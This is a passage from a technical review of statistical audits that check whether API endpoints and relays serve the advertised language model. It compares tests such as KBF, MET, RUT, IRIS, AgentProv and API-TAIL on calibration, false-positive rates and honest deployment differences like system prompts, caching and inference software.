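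The auditor then sends the 317 questions to the suspect endpoint, discards answers that contain no usable number, and counts the mismatches, k. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's mismatch rate is no higher than p₀. The p-value is the probability of k or more mismatches at a rate of exactly p₀, and the auditor flags the endpoint if it is below 5%. Assuming that all 317 answers are usable:

| Mismatches | Mismatch rate | p-value | Verdict |
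|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 99.7% | SAME |
| 13 | 4.1% | 53% | SAME |
| 19 | 6.0% | 6.3% | SAME |
| 20 | 6.3% | 3.8% | DIFFERENT |

The auditor therefore flags at 20 mismatches, four times as many as the reference had with itself.

### What the margin costs

KBF's nominal level is 5%, but its actual FPR for an endpoint that behaves like the reference is far lower. If the true mismatch rate is 1.6%, the chance of 20 or more mismatches in 317 answers is about 2 in 10 million. That figure is for this particular calibration. Averaged over all the calibrations the auditor might have obtained, the FPR is about 0.07%.

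The reason is that KBF allows for bad luck twice. The upper bound allows for an unusually lucky calibration, and the 5% test then allows for an unusually unlucky audit at that inflated rate. Adding the two steps' error rates gives a worst case of 6%, since the bound can be too low 1% of the time and the test can err 5% of the time when it isn't. But an honest endpoint's risk of false accusation approaches 6% only if its true rate is close to p₀, and for most calibrations it isn't.

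The margin also protects honest relays whose settings differ somewhat from the reference's. If a relay's settings double the mismatch rate to 3.2%, the audit still flags it only about 0.3% of the time. But the audit flags a dishonest relay with the same mismatch rate just as rarely. It has an 80% chance of flagging an endpoint only when the endpoint's true mismatch rate reaches about 7.4%.

The auditor can recover much of this sensitivity by calibrating more. The table below compares three ways of setting GPT-5.4's threshold. The last row shows the hypothetical case where the auditor retests the reference ten times and finds 50 mismatches in 3,170 answers, the same rate as before.

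| Rate assumed under the null | Flags at | Chance of flagging an endpoint with a true rate of 1.6% | True rate flagged 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6%, the observed rate | 10 mismatches | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 4.1%, the upper bound after one retest | 20 mismatches | 0.00002% | 7.4% |
| 2.2%, the upper bound after ten retests | 12 mismatches | 0.5% | 4.6% |

The top row looks attractive only because it relies on the observed rate being correct. Ten retests give nearly the same sensitivity without relying on that, but they require nine more rounds of questions to the reference. The auditor runs these rounds once for each set of questions, not once for each audit. Fang and colleagues recommend more calibration, spread over different days, accounts and regions, before anyone uses the test where the stakes are high.

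A full substitution usually produces so many mismatches that the margin doesn't matter. When Fang and colleagues tested four models on one another's boundary questions, the other models failed to reproduce between 21% and 56% of the stored answers. The margin matters for mixed routing. Suppose the substitute mismatches on 40% of GPT-5.4's questions and the relay decides separately for each question whether to use it. With the threshold of 20, the audit has an 80% chance of catching the relay if it substitutes on about 15% of questions, compared with about 8% for the threshold of 12.

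The threshold also depends heavily on the questions. When Fang and colleagues generated a new set for GPT-5.4 in September 2026, the reference model's own answers disagreed on 7.7% of 531 questions. The same calculation gives a p₀ of about 10.8%, so the auditor flags at a mismatch rate of about 13%. That is twice as high as before, even though the new set has more questions and the reference is nominally the same model.

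One experiment tested the screening step with GPT-5.4 as the reference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the substitute and 200 questions per audit. When screening required the reference to give the same answer three times, KBF caught the substitute in 99 of 100 trials. Without that requirement, p₀ rose and KBF caught the substitute in only 49. Neither version flagged the reference itself in any of 100 trials.

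### When the guarantees fail

All three tests treat responses as independent, but this may not hold for KBF, which sends up to ten questions per request to save money. The answers in a batch share a context, so whatever disturbs one may disturb the others. GPT-5.4's 317 questions fill a little over 30 requests. An honest endpoint that gave plausible but wrong numbers throughout two full requests, perhaps by shifting every answer down a line, would produce the 20 mismatches needed for a flag. If the answers were independent, the probability of an honest endpoint reaching that total would be 2 in 10 million.

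Milder clustering has a smaller effect. If answers in the same batch have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the mismatch count is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. An endpoint with a true rate of exactly p₀ would then reach 20 mismatches roughly 9% of the time instead of 3.8%. An endpoint with a rate of 1.6% would still rarely reach 20, so the margin that makes KBF less sensitive also gives some protection when answers are not independent.

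Fang and colleagues retry batches whose answers seem misaligned, and they acknowledge that their p-values depend on the answers being independent. Their separate test for mixed routing does not need independence within a batch, because it counts each batch as one observation. Zhang, Zhang and Qin similarly use the number of API calls as their sample size, because the symbols within a response depend on one another. Mismatch rates can differ between questions without causing a problem. As long as the answers are independent, mixing stable and unstable questions makes the total number of mismatches less variable than the binomial formula assumes, so large counts are rarer.

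Caching also breaks independence. A provider that stores responses and reuses them for identical or similar prompts may send an auditor who requests ten responses the same one ten times. Gao and colleagues audited commercial endpoints in 2024 and found that one provider, Fireworks AI, disclosed such a cache. An auditor using MET who sends 25 prompts ten times each would believe they had 250 independent responses but might have only 25. The repeats would raise the average similarity within the suspect's set, so MET could flag an endpoint that had only ever run the named model. RUT uses each prompt only once, so repetition within an audit cannot affect it.

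For KBF, a cache at the reference is more dangerous than one at the suspect. If the reference returns stored answers during the retest, the auditor counts no mismatches, which lowers p₀ to 1.4% and the threshold from 20 mismatches to 9. An honest relay without a cache, whose true rate is 1.6%, then has a 6.7% chance of being flagged, and the chance would be much higher for a model whose answers vary more. A retest with no mismatches is therefore a reason to check for caching before concluding that the questions are stable.

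Shuffling labels also assumes that the two sets of responses differ only in the choice of model. Gao and colleagues tried to collect each endpoint's responses within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests spread some collections over several days. If an auditor samples the reference one week and the suspect the next, and the developer updates the model in between, the test may detect the update. Alternating requests between the two endpoints reduces this risk.

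The settings have to match too. When Gao and colleagues compared three models at temperature 1 with the same models at temperature 0.5, MET flagged the difference every time. An honest relay that ignored the auditor's requested temperature would therefore almost certainly fail, even though the test's nominal false positive rate is 5%. RUT is also sensitive to temperature. Zhu and colleagues consider this desirable because users want providers to apply the settings they request, but such a flag is not evidence of a different model. KBF is less sensitive to such changes because it sends its audit questions at temperature 0 and tolerates small numerical differences.

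Formatting can also change the verdict. When Zhu and colleagues tested a copy of Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face, a version of MET flagged the endpoint in every trial, while RUT flagged it in 19%. MET did so because each response was missing its initial space, which shifted every character by one position and ruined the Hamming comparison. Once the researchers restored the space, MET's flag rate fell to 21%.

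Hardware is harder to match because customers seldom know what a provider uses. When Zhu and colleagues compared three models with the same models on a different type of graphics processor, RUT falsely flagged 6% to 9% of trials as substitutions, and their version of MET falsely flagged 8% to 14%. Both tests had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

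## Honest deployment differences that trigger false accusations

A 5% false-positive rate applies only to endpoints that behave exactly like the reference. If an honest provider uses a different system prompt or sampling settings, its output distribution differs from the reference, and a powerful test of strict equality should reject it. Collecting more data makes this false accusation more likely. In the invented audit of 100 questions, the auditor flagged the honest relay with unusual settings 28% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same nominal level, the rate would rise to about 98%.

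### Where the differences come from

Some differences change the text the model receives. The host's software places each request in a chat template, fixed wording that marks who is speaking, and may add a system prompt. Wang and colleagues ran their token-count check on 75 OpenRouter endpoints, and 44% returned a different prompt-token count from the one the model's official template would produce. The same surplus on every request is the clearest sign of a hidden prompt, but only nine endpoints showed this pattern. The surplus was a single token for five of them, and the largest was 25 tokens. Many of the other mismatches may come from small variations in the template, which can also change the model's input.

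Other differences affect how the software picks each token. Hosts choose a default temperature, may exclude unlikely tokens, and may penalize tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token already used. At temperature 1, a penalty of 1.5 cuts such a token's odds by a factor of about 4.5. According to *API-TAIL*, the developer of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B applies a penalty of about this size on its own endpoint. An auditor who runs the published weights without a penalty could therefore falsely accuse the developer of serving a different model.

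Inference software, the program that loads the weights and generates the text, is harder for an auditor to identify. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 such programs and compared five popular ones with a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and processor the same and set the temperature to 0. On 1,319 school maths problems, the small reasoning model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama. Its answers differed between the two programs on 27% of the problems.

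Most of that gap came from default settings. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to the prompt, even when the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged, and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. The penalty probably had such a large effect because working through a maths problem means repeating the same numbers. LMDeploy scored about five points below the reference program, and an added marker accounted for nearly all of that gap. The other three programs came within 0.3 points of the reference.

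Outputs can still differ when the settings match. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Inference programs order their sums differently to save time. The small differences in the totals build up through the model's layers and can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. At temperature 0, the model then writes a different token, and the rest of the response may diverge. LMDeploy breaks exact ties according to which parallel calculation finishes first.

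Because Pape and colleagues ran benchmarks rather than audits, the effect on false-positive rates is partly guesswork. Rounding is probably a minor problem for tests that sample at a higher temperature. In most of their comparisons, it changed the top token's probability by about 1% or less, which barely alters the distribution of responses. This fits the modest rise in false flags that Zhu and colleagues saw when they changed the processor. A hidden penalty or an added marker is a bigger problem because it can shift probabilities substantially at any temperature. The benchmarks also leave out complications of commercial hosting, such as processing many customers' requests together.

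### Adding a system message

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the system message. They compared each of five small open-weight models without a system message to the same model with one of three messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights never changed, so every flag was a false accusation of substitution.

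The AgentProv paper tested AgentProv, MET, RUT, and an adapted version of LLMmap. LLMmap was designed to identify a model from its answers to a few fixed questions. The adapted version compares numerical summaries of what the responses mean.

| System message | MET | RUT | Adapted LLMmap | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
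| Customer-service prompt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

MET flagged three of the five models when the system message was a single space. The space carries no instruction, but the chat template adds markers around it, and the model processes those markers along with the question. RUT flagged only one model with the space but all five with the customer-service prompt.

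MET's result partly reflects the size of the samples. Wang and colleagues collected 1,250 responses per endpoint, five times as many as Gao and colleagues used in most of their simulations. A larger sample makes small but real differences easier to detect, so MET would probably have flagged fewer models with its usual sample size. The comparison with AgentProv was still fairly even, since AgentProv used 1,000 responses per endpoint. MET also did not flag models indiscriminately, since it flagged none of 36 models when both sides used identical settings.

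A follow-up used six models, including two with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two kinds of longer prompt. One was a safety preamble telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The other came from an agent framework (software that lets a model act through tools) and told the model to make one well-formed call to a tool from a fixed list. MET flagged four of the six under each prompt, and RUT flagged all six under both. AgentProv flagged none with the safety preamble and two with the agent prompt.

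### Six ways to deploy the same model

Fang and colleagues ran a broader test with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each deployed in six ways. One deployment had no role prompt and a temperature of 0. The other five gave the model a role, such as customer support or medical triage, at temperatures between 0 and 0.7, and two of these also added retrieved documents to the request. The endpoint served the named model in 30 trials and a substitute in 60.

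The competing methods were MET, LLMmap, ZeroPrint (the prompt-rewording method) and IRIS. IRIS, by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, requests random strings and counts those that are unusual for the named model.

| Method | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Detections in 60 substitution trials |
|---|---|---|
| MET | 29 (97%) | 60 (100%) |
| ZeroPrint | 23 (77%) | 45 (75%) |
| LLMmap | 19 (63%) | 46 (77%) |
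| IRIS | 6 (20%) | 48 (80%) |
| KBF | 0 (0%) | 60 (100%) |

MET caught every substitute, but it flagged 89 of the 90 trials, so its flags carried almost no information. ZeroPrint flagged honest endpoints slightly more often than substitutes. IRIS was four times as likely to flag a substitute as an honest endpoint, so its flags are useful evidence but far too weak to support an accusation.

In both papers, the proposed method did best. This is to be expected, since people publish methods that work, but the results also depend on how the rival methods were set up. MET flagged four of five honest endpoints even without a role prompt, probably because they ran at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same response every time. MET needs some randomness in the responses it compares. An auditor who knew the endpoint's temperature could have generated the reference responses at the same temperature.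 IRIS was at a similar disadvantage, because Fang and colleagues calibrated it once at temperature 1 and kept that calibration for all six deployments.

LLMmap's false alarm rate barely depended on the deployment. It flagged three of five honest endpoints in the plainest deployment, which had no role prompt and a temperature of 0, and 16 of 25 in the others. Fang and colleagues flagged an endpoint whenever LLMmap's closest stored fingerprint belonged to another model. Wang and colleagues used a different rule, so the two LLMmap results are not comparable.

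KBF's question screening covers temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and none of the six deployments went above 0.7. This screening is a sensible way to make the test robust, but it gave KBF an advantage in these trials, which mostly stayed within the range it covered.

KBF made some false accusations in harsher conditions. In 15 trials with deliberately awkward settings, it falsely flagged GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 1, and Kimi K2 when a system prompt asked for approximate answers. In another 80 trials it made two false accusations, both against GLM-4.7-Flash, a cheap model whose answers during calibration had contradicted its recorded ones 16% of the time. It made none in four trials that sent the questions through coding agents, although one of those agents adds about 30 kilobytes of instructions.

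The two experiments are evidence about what goes wrong when an auditor applies a test calibrated under one set of conditions to another. They don't establish whether KBF or AgentProv is more robust, because neither paper compares them.

### Measuring what settings barely change

One remedy is to measure behaviour that depends on the model much more than on its settings. KBF uses facts the model recalls consistently, and AgentProv uses the model's choice of tools.

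AgentProv offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. One prompt is a request to schedule a team meeting, with four calendar tools that have different names but identical descriptions. Models learn different preferences among such names in training. The auditor sends each of 20 such prompts 50 times to the reference and 50 times to the suspect, shuffling the order of the tools. Failing to call a tool or making a malformed call also counts as a choice.

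The test statistic adds up the squared differences between the two sets of choices:

T = Σ [(reference count − suspect count) / 1,000]²

The sum covers every option in all 20 prompts, and 1,000 is the total number of responses from each endpoint. Suppose the reference picks the four tools 40, 8, 2 and 0 times on the calendar prompt, and the suspect picks them 30, 15, 5 and 0 times. This prompt adds (10² + 7² + 3²) / 1,000², or 0.000158, to T. If all 20 prompts differed this much, T would be about 0.003, roughly twice the typical distance that Wang and colleagues measured between models from different families.

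To find the threshold, the auditor shuffles the endpoint labels as in MET, but only among responses to the same prompt. After 1,000 shuffles, the auditor flags the suspect if the observed T exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. T is a sum over prompts, so the auditor can see which prompts contributed most to a flag.

A customer-service prompt may change every sentence a model writes without changing which calendar tool it prefers, but AgentProv is vulnerable to prompts that concern tools. The agent framework's instructions caused two of its three false accusations in these experiments, and the third came from Gemma-3-1B, which began to format its tool calls differently under the customer-service prompt. KBF, which asks for numbers, similarly failed when a system prompt asked for approximate ones. Before trusting a flag, the auditor should consider whether an ordinary setting could have directly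 changed the behaviour the test measures.

A signal that ignores settings will also miss some changes that customers care about. When Wang and colleagues stored the weights of Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, MET and RUT flagged the result, but AgentProv did not. Fang and colleagues tried KBF on nine hosts of two models. Some of the hosts stored the weights at 4 or 8 bits, but KBF flagged none of the nine. A more sensitive test that compared answers question by question distinguished three of the five GLM-4.7 hosts from the full-precision reference. Whether KBF's passes for those three were errors depends on what the hosts had told their customers.

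### Testing against many configurations at once

The other remedy is to keep measuring text but use a composite null hypothesis, so that the auditor flags an endpoint only if no legitimate configuration explains its responses. Gao and colleagues did this for two levels of precision. *API-TAIL* uses a list of 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and type of request. The list covers different temperatures and cutoffs, a default system prompt, several penalties, and weights stored at 8 or 4 bits.

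API-TAIL assumes that honest settings shift all of an endpoint's responses together, while a provider that substitutes on some requests produces individual outliers. It therefore removes the common shift and counts the remaining outliers.

It starts by scoring how surprising each response is to the named model, which the auditor runs locally. The surprisal of a token, s, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. At each position the model's own probabilities also determine the average surprisal to expect, H, and its variance, σ². All three depend on the temperature T. The score of a response is

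z(T) = Σ [s(T) − H(T)] / √Σ σ²(T)

with both sums running over its tokens. Suppose that in a 30-token response the expected surprisals add up to 15 and the variances to 30. A typical genuine response would have a total surprisal within about 5.5 of 15, because the square root of 30 is 5.5. A response with a total of 33 has a score of 18 / 5.5, or 3.3, so it is more than three standard deviations too surprising.

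The auditor doesn't know the provider's real temperature, and a wrong guess would make every response look too surprising or too predictable. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. If the provider sampled at 0.9 when the auditor had requested 0.5, the fitted temperature moves towards 0.9 and the apparent anomaly mostly disappears. Substitution changes the fitted temperature much less. In one experiment with 10% substitution, the average rose only from 0.50 to 0.57.

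After the fit, the auditor counts the responses with a score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest endpoint would produce such a response about once in 740, or 0.27 times in an audit of 200. Real text is less tidy, and some settings, such as a repetition penalty, change it in ways that no temperature can reproduce. The auditor therefore runs the named model locally under each configuration in the list, simulates many honest audits and records the 95th percentile of the count. The threshold is the largest of these percentiles:

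τ = the maximum, over all listed configurations, of the 95th percentile of the count

Suppose the number of responses scoring above 3 has a 95th percentile of 3 with default settings, 4 with a system prompt and 7 with a repetition penalty. The auditor then flags the endpoint only if that number exceeds 7. An honest endpoint with any of these configurations is flagged at most 5% of the time, apart from simulation error. In the main experiments, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 out of 200 responses.

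A standard maximum-likelihood fit of the temperature gives more weight to responses whose surprisal is more variable, while API-TAIL weights all responses equally. The two methods choose almost the same temperature, but the standard fit leaves more outliers in honest text. It also raised one threshold from 5 to 10, and a higher threshold misses more substitutions.

The guarantee covers only the listed configurations, so *API-TAIL* also tested real endpoints with unknown settings. Of these, 26 were ordinary hosts of Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and *API-TAIL* simulated 4,000 audits of 200 responses for each. Some audits used responses of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and the others used responses of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings.

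| Endpoints | Flag rate, short responses | Flag rate, long responses |
|---|---|---|
| 17 ordinary Qwen hosts | up to 3.5% | up to 0.2% |
| 9 ordinary Gemma hosts | up to 0.3% | up to 6.9% |
| Qwen host that injects its own system prompt | 79% | 99% |
| 3 Qwen hosts with 4-bit weights | up to 0.3% | 0% |
| 5 Gemma hosts with 4-bit weights | 0.4% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 52.5% |

The results for ordinary hosts are good, especially because the researchers fixed the list and thresholds before scoring any of the endpoints' responses. One Gemma host still exceeded 5%, probably because its settings are somewhat outside the list.

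The researchers included penalties in the list because an earlier study of theirs had found one on the Qwen developer's endpoint. When they removed the five configurations with penalties and recalibrated, that endpoint's flag rate on short responses rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. An auditor who had never profiled the endpoint might have left penalties out, and would then have falsely accused the model's own developer at the higher rate.

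System prompts are harder to cover than penalties because they can contain any text, whereas a penalty is a single number whose plausible range can be represented by a few values. The list already included a default system prompt, but this did not protect the host that injected its own. Fitting the temperature doesn't help much either, since new instructions can change what the model writes about as well as how predictably it writes.

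### Who decides which settings are legitimate

The highest false-alarm rate of 6.9% counts only the 26 endpoints that the researchers called ordinary. These endpoints advertised weights of at least 8 bits or gave no precision, documented no system prompt of their own, and followed the requested temperature. The researchers put ten other endpoints in a separate category and did not count flags on them as false alarms. If all 36 were honest, six would have false-alarm rates above the paper's 10% limit on at least one type of request, and the highest rate would be 99%.

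The categories are also somewhat inconsistent. The list of legitimate configurations includes weights stored as 4-bit integers, but hosts that use a different 4-bit format are outside the group that the audit must avoid flagging. The audit could therefore flag a host whose configuration is very close to a permitted one, and the flag would not count as an error.

Researchers disagree about whether flags caused by prompts are false positives. Zhu and colleagues aim to detect any observable deviation, including one caused by an injected prompt. They tested RUT on hidden prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules and counted the flags as successes. Wang and colleagues count flags caused by system prompts as false positives because the weights are the same. A customer would probably want the jailbreak flagged but not the single space, so neither rule works for every prompt.

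Fang and colleagues struggle to apply a single standard to added retrieval, even within one paper. Two of their six deployments add retrieved documents, and they count a flag on either as a false alarm. But when they define the scope of their audit, they write that a relay that secretly adds retrieval to a bare model is no longer serving the same endpoint. The two cases differ in whether the retrieval is secret, which no test of responses can measure.

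Disclosure is therefore a better basis for drawing the line than any technical property. Gao and colleagues also object mainly to changes that providers don't tell customers about. Under a disclosure rule, a provider that publishes its system prompt and precision is audited against them. A provider that advertises 16-bit weights but serves 4-bit ones violates the rule, even if many other hosts do the same. The rule also limits how many configurations the list of accepted ones can include. The threshold is the maximum over that list, so an addition can raise it but never lower it, and unnecessary additions may give a dishonest provider more room to substitute.

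Auditors can't rely on disclosure alone. Of the nine providers that Gao and colleagues audited in 2024, only two had disclosed an optimization that changes the output. Providers are unlikely to document one extra token in a template, and it would be wrong to call that fraud. A workable list of acceptable settings would include those on the developer's own endpoint, those the audited provider has published, and a few common variations that the auditor names in advance.

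When an endpoint still fails, the auditor can often test a suspected cause. If the provider has published its system prompt, the auditor can add the same prompt to the reference and repeat the audit. For a closed model, this means sending the prompt to the developer's API. *API-TAIL* does not report such a test for the host it flagged in 79% to 99% of audits, although that host documents injecting a prompt. If adding the prompt to the reference removed the flag, the auditor would have no reason to accuse the host of substitution.

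## Measuring the false-positive rate

A test's real false-positive rate can differ from its nominal level. Researchers measure the real rate by running the test on endpoints they know serve the advertised model and counting how often it flags a substitution.

### Same-reference trials

In a same-reference trial, the researcher audits a model against itself, so any flag is a false positive. The estimated false-positive rate is the number of flags divided by the number of trials. The estimate is fair only if the responses in the trials were not used to set up the test.

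Zhang, Zhang and Qin's random-string test, IRIS, counts tells (responses unusual enough to pass a preset cutoff). To evaluate it, they divide the named model's responses into three separate splits. They use one to set the cutoff so that 5% of the responses in that split are tells, another to measure how often honest responses are tells, and the last to stand in for the suspect endpoint.

The false-positive rate is worth measuring again on new honest responses, even when the cutoff was set to make it 5%, because the cutoff guarantees that rate only for the responses used to set it. If there were 100 of them, only five lie above the cutoff, so the rate among new honest responses could easily be 3% or 9%.

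Choosing a threshold using the same responses that test it is a worse mistake. When Fang and colleagues tried fixed margins, 4 percentage points was the smallest that flagged none of the 16 honest retests. Reporting an FPR of 0 out of 16 at that margin would be misleading, because some margin gives zero flags for any 16 retests. If an auditor sets the margin just above the worst of the 16, a new honest retest has a 1 in 17 chance of exceeding it, because each of the 17 is equally likely to be the worst, so the real FPR would be 5.9%.

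Fang and colleagues chose ZeroPrint's threshold using the same similarity scores on which they then tested it, so its measured error rates are probably too low. KBF's result in the same paper avoids this problem because its threshold comes from a separate calibration.

The splits also have to be large enough. In another test of IRIS, Zhang, Zhang and Qin calibrated each pair of a claimed model and a possible substitute with only about 33 responses. The FPR averaged 1.3%, but it exceeded the 5% target for 10% of pairs and reached 47.5% for one. The procedure tried four cutoffs and kept the one with the shortest expected audit, which favours cutoffs that look good by luck. Applying a stricter error limit to each of the four lowered the highest FPR to 16.8% but made audits longer.

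### What a clean record shows

Fang and colleagues ran same-reference trials of KBF on 16 endpoints, fixing the host for each model so that OpenRouter could not switch hosts. They tested four other methods on the same 16 models and a fifth, GateScope, on 12 of them. GateScope, which Lin and colleagues developed for their study of gateways, identifies a model from its answers to factual and competition questions.

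| Method | Nominal level | Flags | Measured FPR | True FPRs that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 5% | 0 of 16 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| GateScope | 1% | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| MET | 5% | 1 of 16 | 6.3% | 0.3% to 26% |
| ZeroPrint | none | 1 of 16 | 6.3% | 0.3% to 26% |
| IRIS | 1% | 4 of 16 | 25% | 9% to 48% |
| LLMmap | none | 5 of 16 | 31.3% | 13% to 55% |

Each end of the range in the last column is a 95% confidence bound. For example, a test with a true FPR of 17% has a 5% chance of producing no flags in 16 trials.

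The results are strong evidence that IRIS and LLMmap, as set up here, flag honest endpoints too often, but they barely distinguish the other four methods. A test with a true FPR of exactly 5% would average 0.8 flags in 16 trials and produce none 44% of the time, so KBF's zero flags and MET's single flag are both unsurprising.

For a clean record, the upper bound has a simple formula. If the true FPR is f and the trials are independent, the chance of no flags in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

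f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. In September 2026 Fang and colleagues generated new questions for 28 endpoints and again found no false positives, which lowers the bound to about 10%. Their 30 honest trials under six deployments, also clean, give 9.5%. When trials do produce a flag, the bound is looser. Wang and colleagues put AgentProv's FPR under added system messages at 7%, but that figure is one flag in 15 trials, which fits a true rate as high as 28%.

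A researcher needs 59 independent trials without a flag to show that an FPR is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Even a good test may fail the 59-trial check, since a test with a true FPR of 1% has a 45% chance of producing at least one flag. If there is one flag, the researcher needs 93 trials in total to show that the rate is below 5%.

Finding 299 independent trials is much harder than paying for them. The requests for 299 KBF audits of Claude Opus 4.6 would cost only about $72.

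### Trials that count for less

Repeated audits of one model are good evidence about that model but weak evidence about others. The 30 clean trials under six deployments involved only five models. If the model alone determined whether KBF raised a false alarm, those trials would count as only five independent trials, and the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 45% instead of 9.5%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If trials on the same model have a correlation of ρ, and each model has m trials, then n trials are worth

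n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With six trials per model and a correlation of 0.2, the 30 trials are worth 15, and the bound is 18%.

Both of KBF's false accusations in the 80-trial experiment were against GLM-4.7-Flash, which is some evidence that false alarms cluster in this way. The experiment tested each of 16 models five times, so if every trial had been equally likely to produce a false accusation, the chance of both being against the same model would have been 5%. Neither GateScope's 12 models nor September's 28 endpoints included GLM-4.7-Flash, so both tests found no false accusations without covering the model most likely to produce one.

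The same caution applies to combining experiments. KBF's 16 original trials and 28 later ones total 44 without a flag, which gives an upper bound of 6.6% on the false-positive rate. But 15 of the models appear in both sets, and counting each model once leaves 29 trials and a bound of almost 10%.

Many published false-positive rates come from simulated audits, which save money by reusing responses. The researcher collects one bank of responses from an endpoint and draws many audits from it at random, as *API-TAIL* does. Thousands of draws make the estimated rate precise for that bank, but they cannot correct the error that arises if the bank is unrepresentative of the endpoint.

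Suppose an audit flags an endpoint when more than 7 of 200 responses are outliers, and 2% of an honest endpoint's responses are outliers. The true false-positive rate (FPR) is 4.9%. A bank of 1,000 responses from the honest endpoint would contain 20 outliers on average, but it might contain 15 or 25. Audits drawn from a bank with 15 would give an FPR of 1.1%, and audits drawn from a bank with 25 would give 13%. Almost a third of banks would be at least this far off, and drawing more audits from the same bank would not correct the error.

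*API-TAIL* partly addresses the problem by repeating the calibration 20 times with new samples. Every endpoint that passed did so all 20 times, so the passes do not depend on a lucky threshold. However, every repeat used the same responses from the audited endpoints.

### Averages and worst cases

An honest provider cares about the false-positive rate (FPR) for its own endpoint, which can be far from the average. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report an average FPR of 1.7% for IRIS across 218 pairs of claimed models and possible substitutes, in simulated audits of 80 responses. The median was zero, but the rate was above 5% for 7.8% of pairs, and for the worst pair the audit falsely accused the honest provider 55.7% of the time.

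They traced the high rates to 22 pairs in which the split that measures the honest tell rate happened to contain no tells. IRIS compares the tell rates in the honest and audited samples with a two-proportion test. For k tells in 80 audited responses and none in 100 honest ones, the test statistic is

z = (k/80) / √[p(1 − p)(1/80 + 1/100)], where p = k/180

The audit flags the endpoint if z is above 2.33, which corresponds to a nominal level of 1%. Five tells are enough to flag it, since they give a z of 2.54. The formula relies on a normal approximation that works badly when one count is zero, and it overstates the evidence from a complete absence of tells.

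For one endpoint, the honest sample contained no tells, but 6.2% of the responses in the audit split were tells. At that rate, a set of 80 responses would contain five or more tells 56% of the time, which agrees with the worst figure in the paper.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin then replaced the approximation with an exact binomial test, and the observed honest rate with a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, much as KBF does. With no tells in 100 responses, the bound is 2.3%, and the audit needs six tells to raise a flag. The average FPR fell to 0.65%, and the share of pairs above 5% fell to 2.8%. The change also reduced power, from 85% to 78% when the substitute answered 30% of requests.

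Even with the correction, the worst pair had an FPR of 39%. The correction allows for ordinary chance variation in the honest sample, but these two samples from the same endpoint differed by more than that. The 39% is probably too high, because it is the largest of 218 noisy estimates. If the two samples were equally large and the endpoint's true tell rate was their average, 3.1%, its FPR would be about 10% with the original test and 4% with the corrected one.

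The 10% limit in *API-TAIL* applies to the worst ordinary host, not to the average. This is a better standard for a test that may lead to public accusations, because a low average can hide a host with a much higher FPR. Among the nine ordinary Gemma hosts, for example, the FPR on long responses averaged 0.9% but was 6.9% for one host.

Even this standard covers only the endpoints in the evaluation. All 26 ordinary hosts met the limit, but any claim about other hosts is based on a sample of 26, no matter how many audits the researchers simulate for each. If the 26 were a random sample, up to 11% of similar hosts could still exceed the limit.

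A measured FPR also applies only to audits of the same length. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS's method for full substitution at a nominal 5%, the real FPR on one kind of request rose from 6% with 4 requests to 18% with 32. A small calibration error can explain this. If the calibration places the honest average 0.13 standard deviations too low, the real FPR is about 8% with 4 requests, because the error is small compared with the chance variation in the average. With 32 requests the average varies less, and the same error raises the FPR to 18%. A longer audit therefore needs a more accurate calibration.

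The requirement is especially demanding for a test that flags an endpoint after a single tell. To keep the FPR of an audit with m requests below 5%, the auditor must show that tells occur in less than 5%/m of honest responses. By the 3/n rule, an auditor who finds no tells in 1,000 honest responses can conclude that the tell rate is below 0.3%, which is enough for an audit of only 16 requests. Finding none in 10,000 would be enough for 166.

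### Why IRIS has two false-positive rates

Zhang, Zhang and Qin report an average FPR of 1.7% for IRIS, while Fang and colleagues found four flags in 16 trials. Both figures can be right, because the two teams ran different versions of the test. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If every endpoint had an FPR of 1.7%, four or more flags in 16 trials would happen about once in 8,000 experiments.

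Zhang, Zhang and Qin compare the suspect's tell rate with a freshly measured rate on honest responses. Fang and colleagues applied the decision rule in the released code, which assumes that the honest rate is 5%. They set the cutoff using 120 calibration responses and then audited each endpoint with 64, where nine tells are enough for a flag. If an honest endpoint's real tell rate is 12%, this audit flags it 36% of the time. A fresh measurement would probably have revealed the higher rate.

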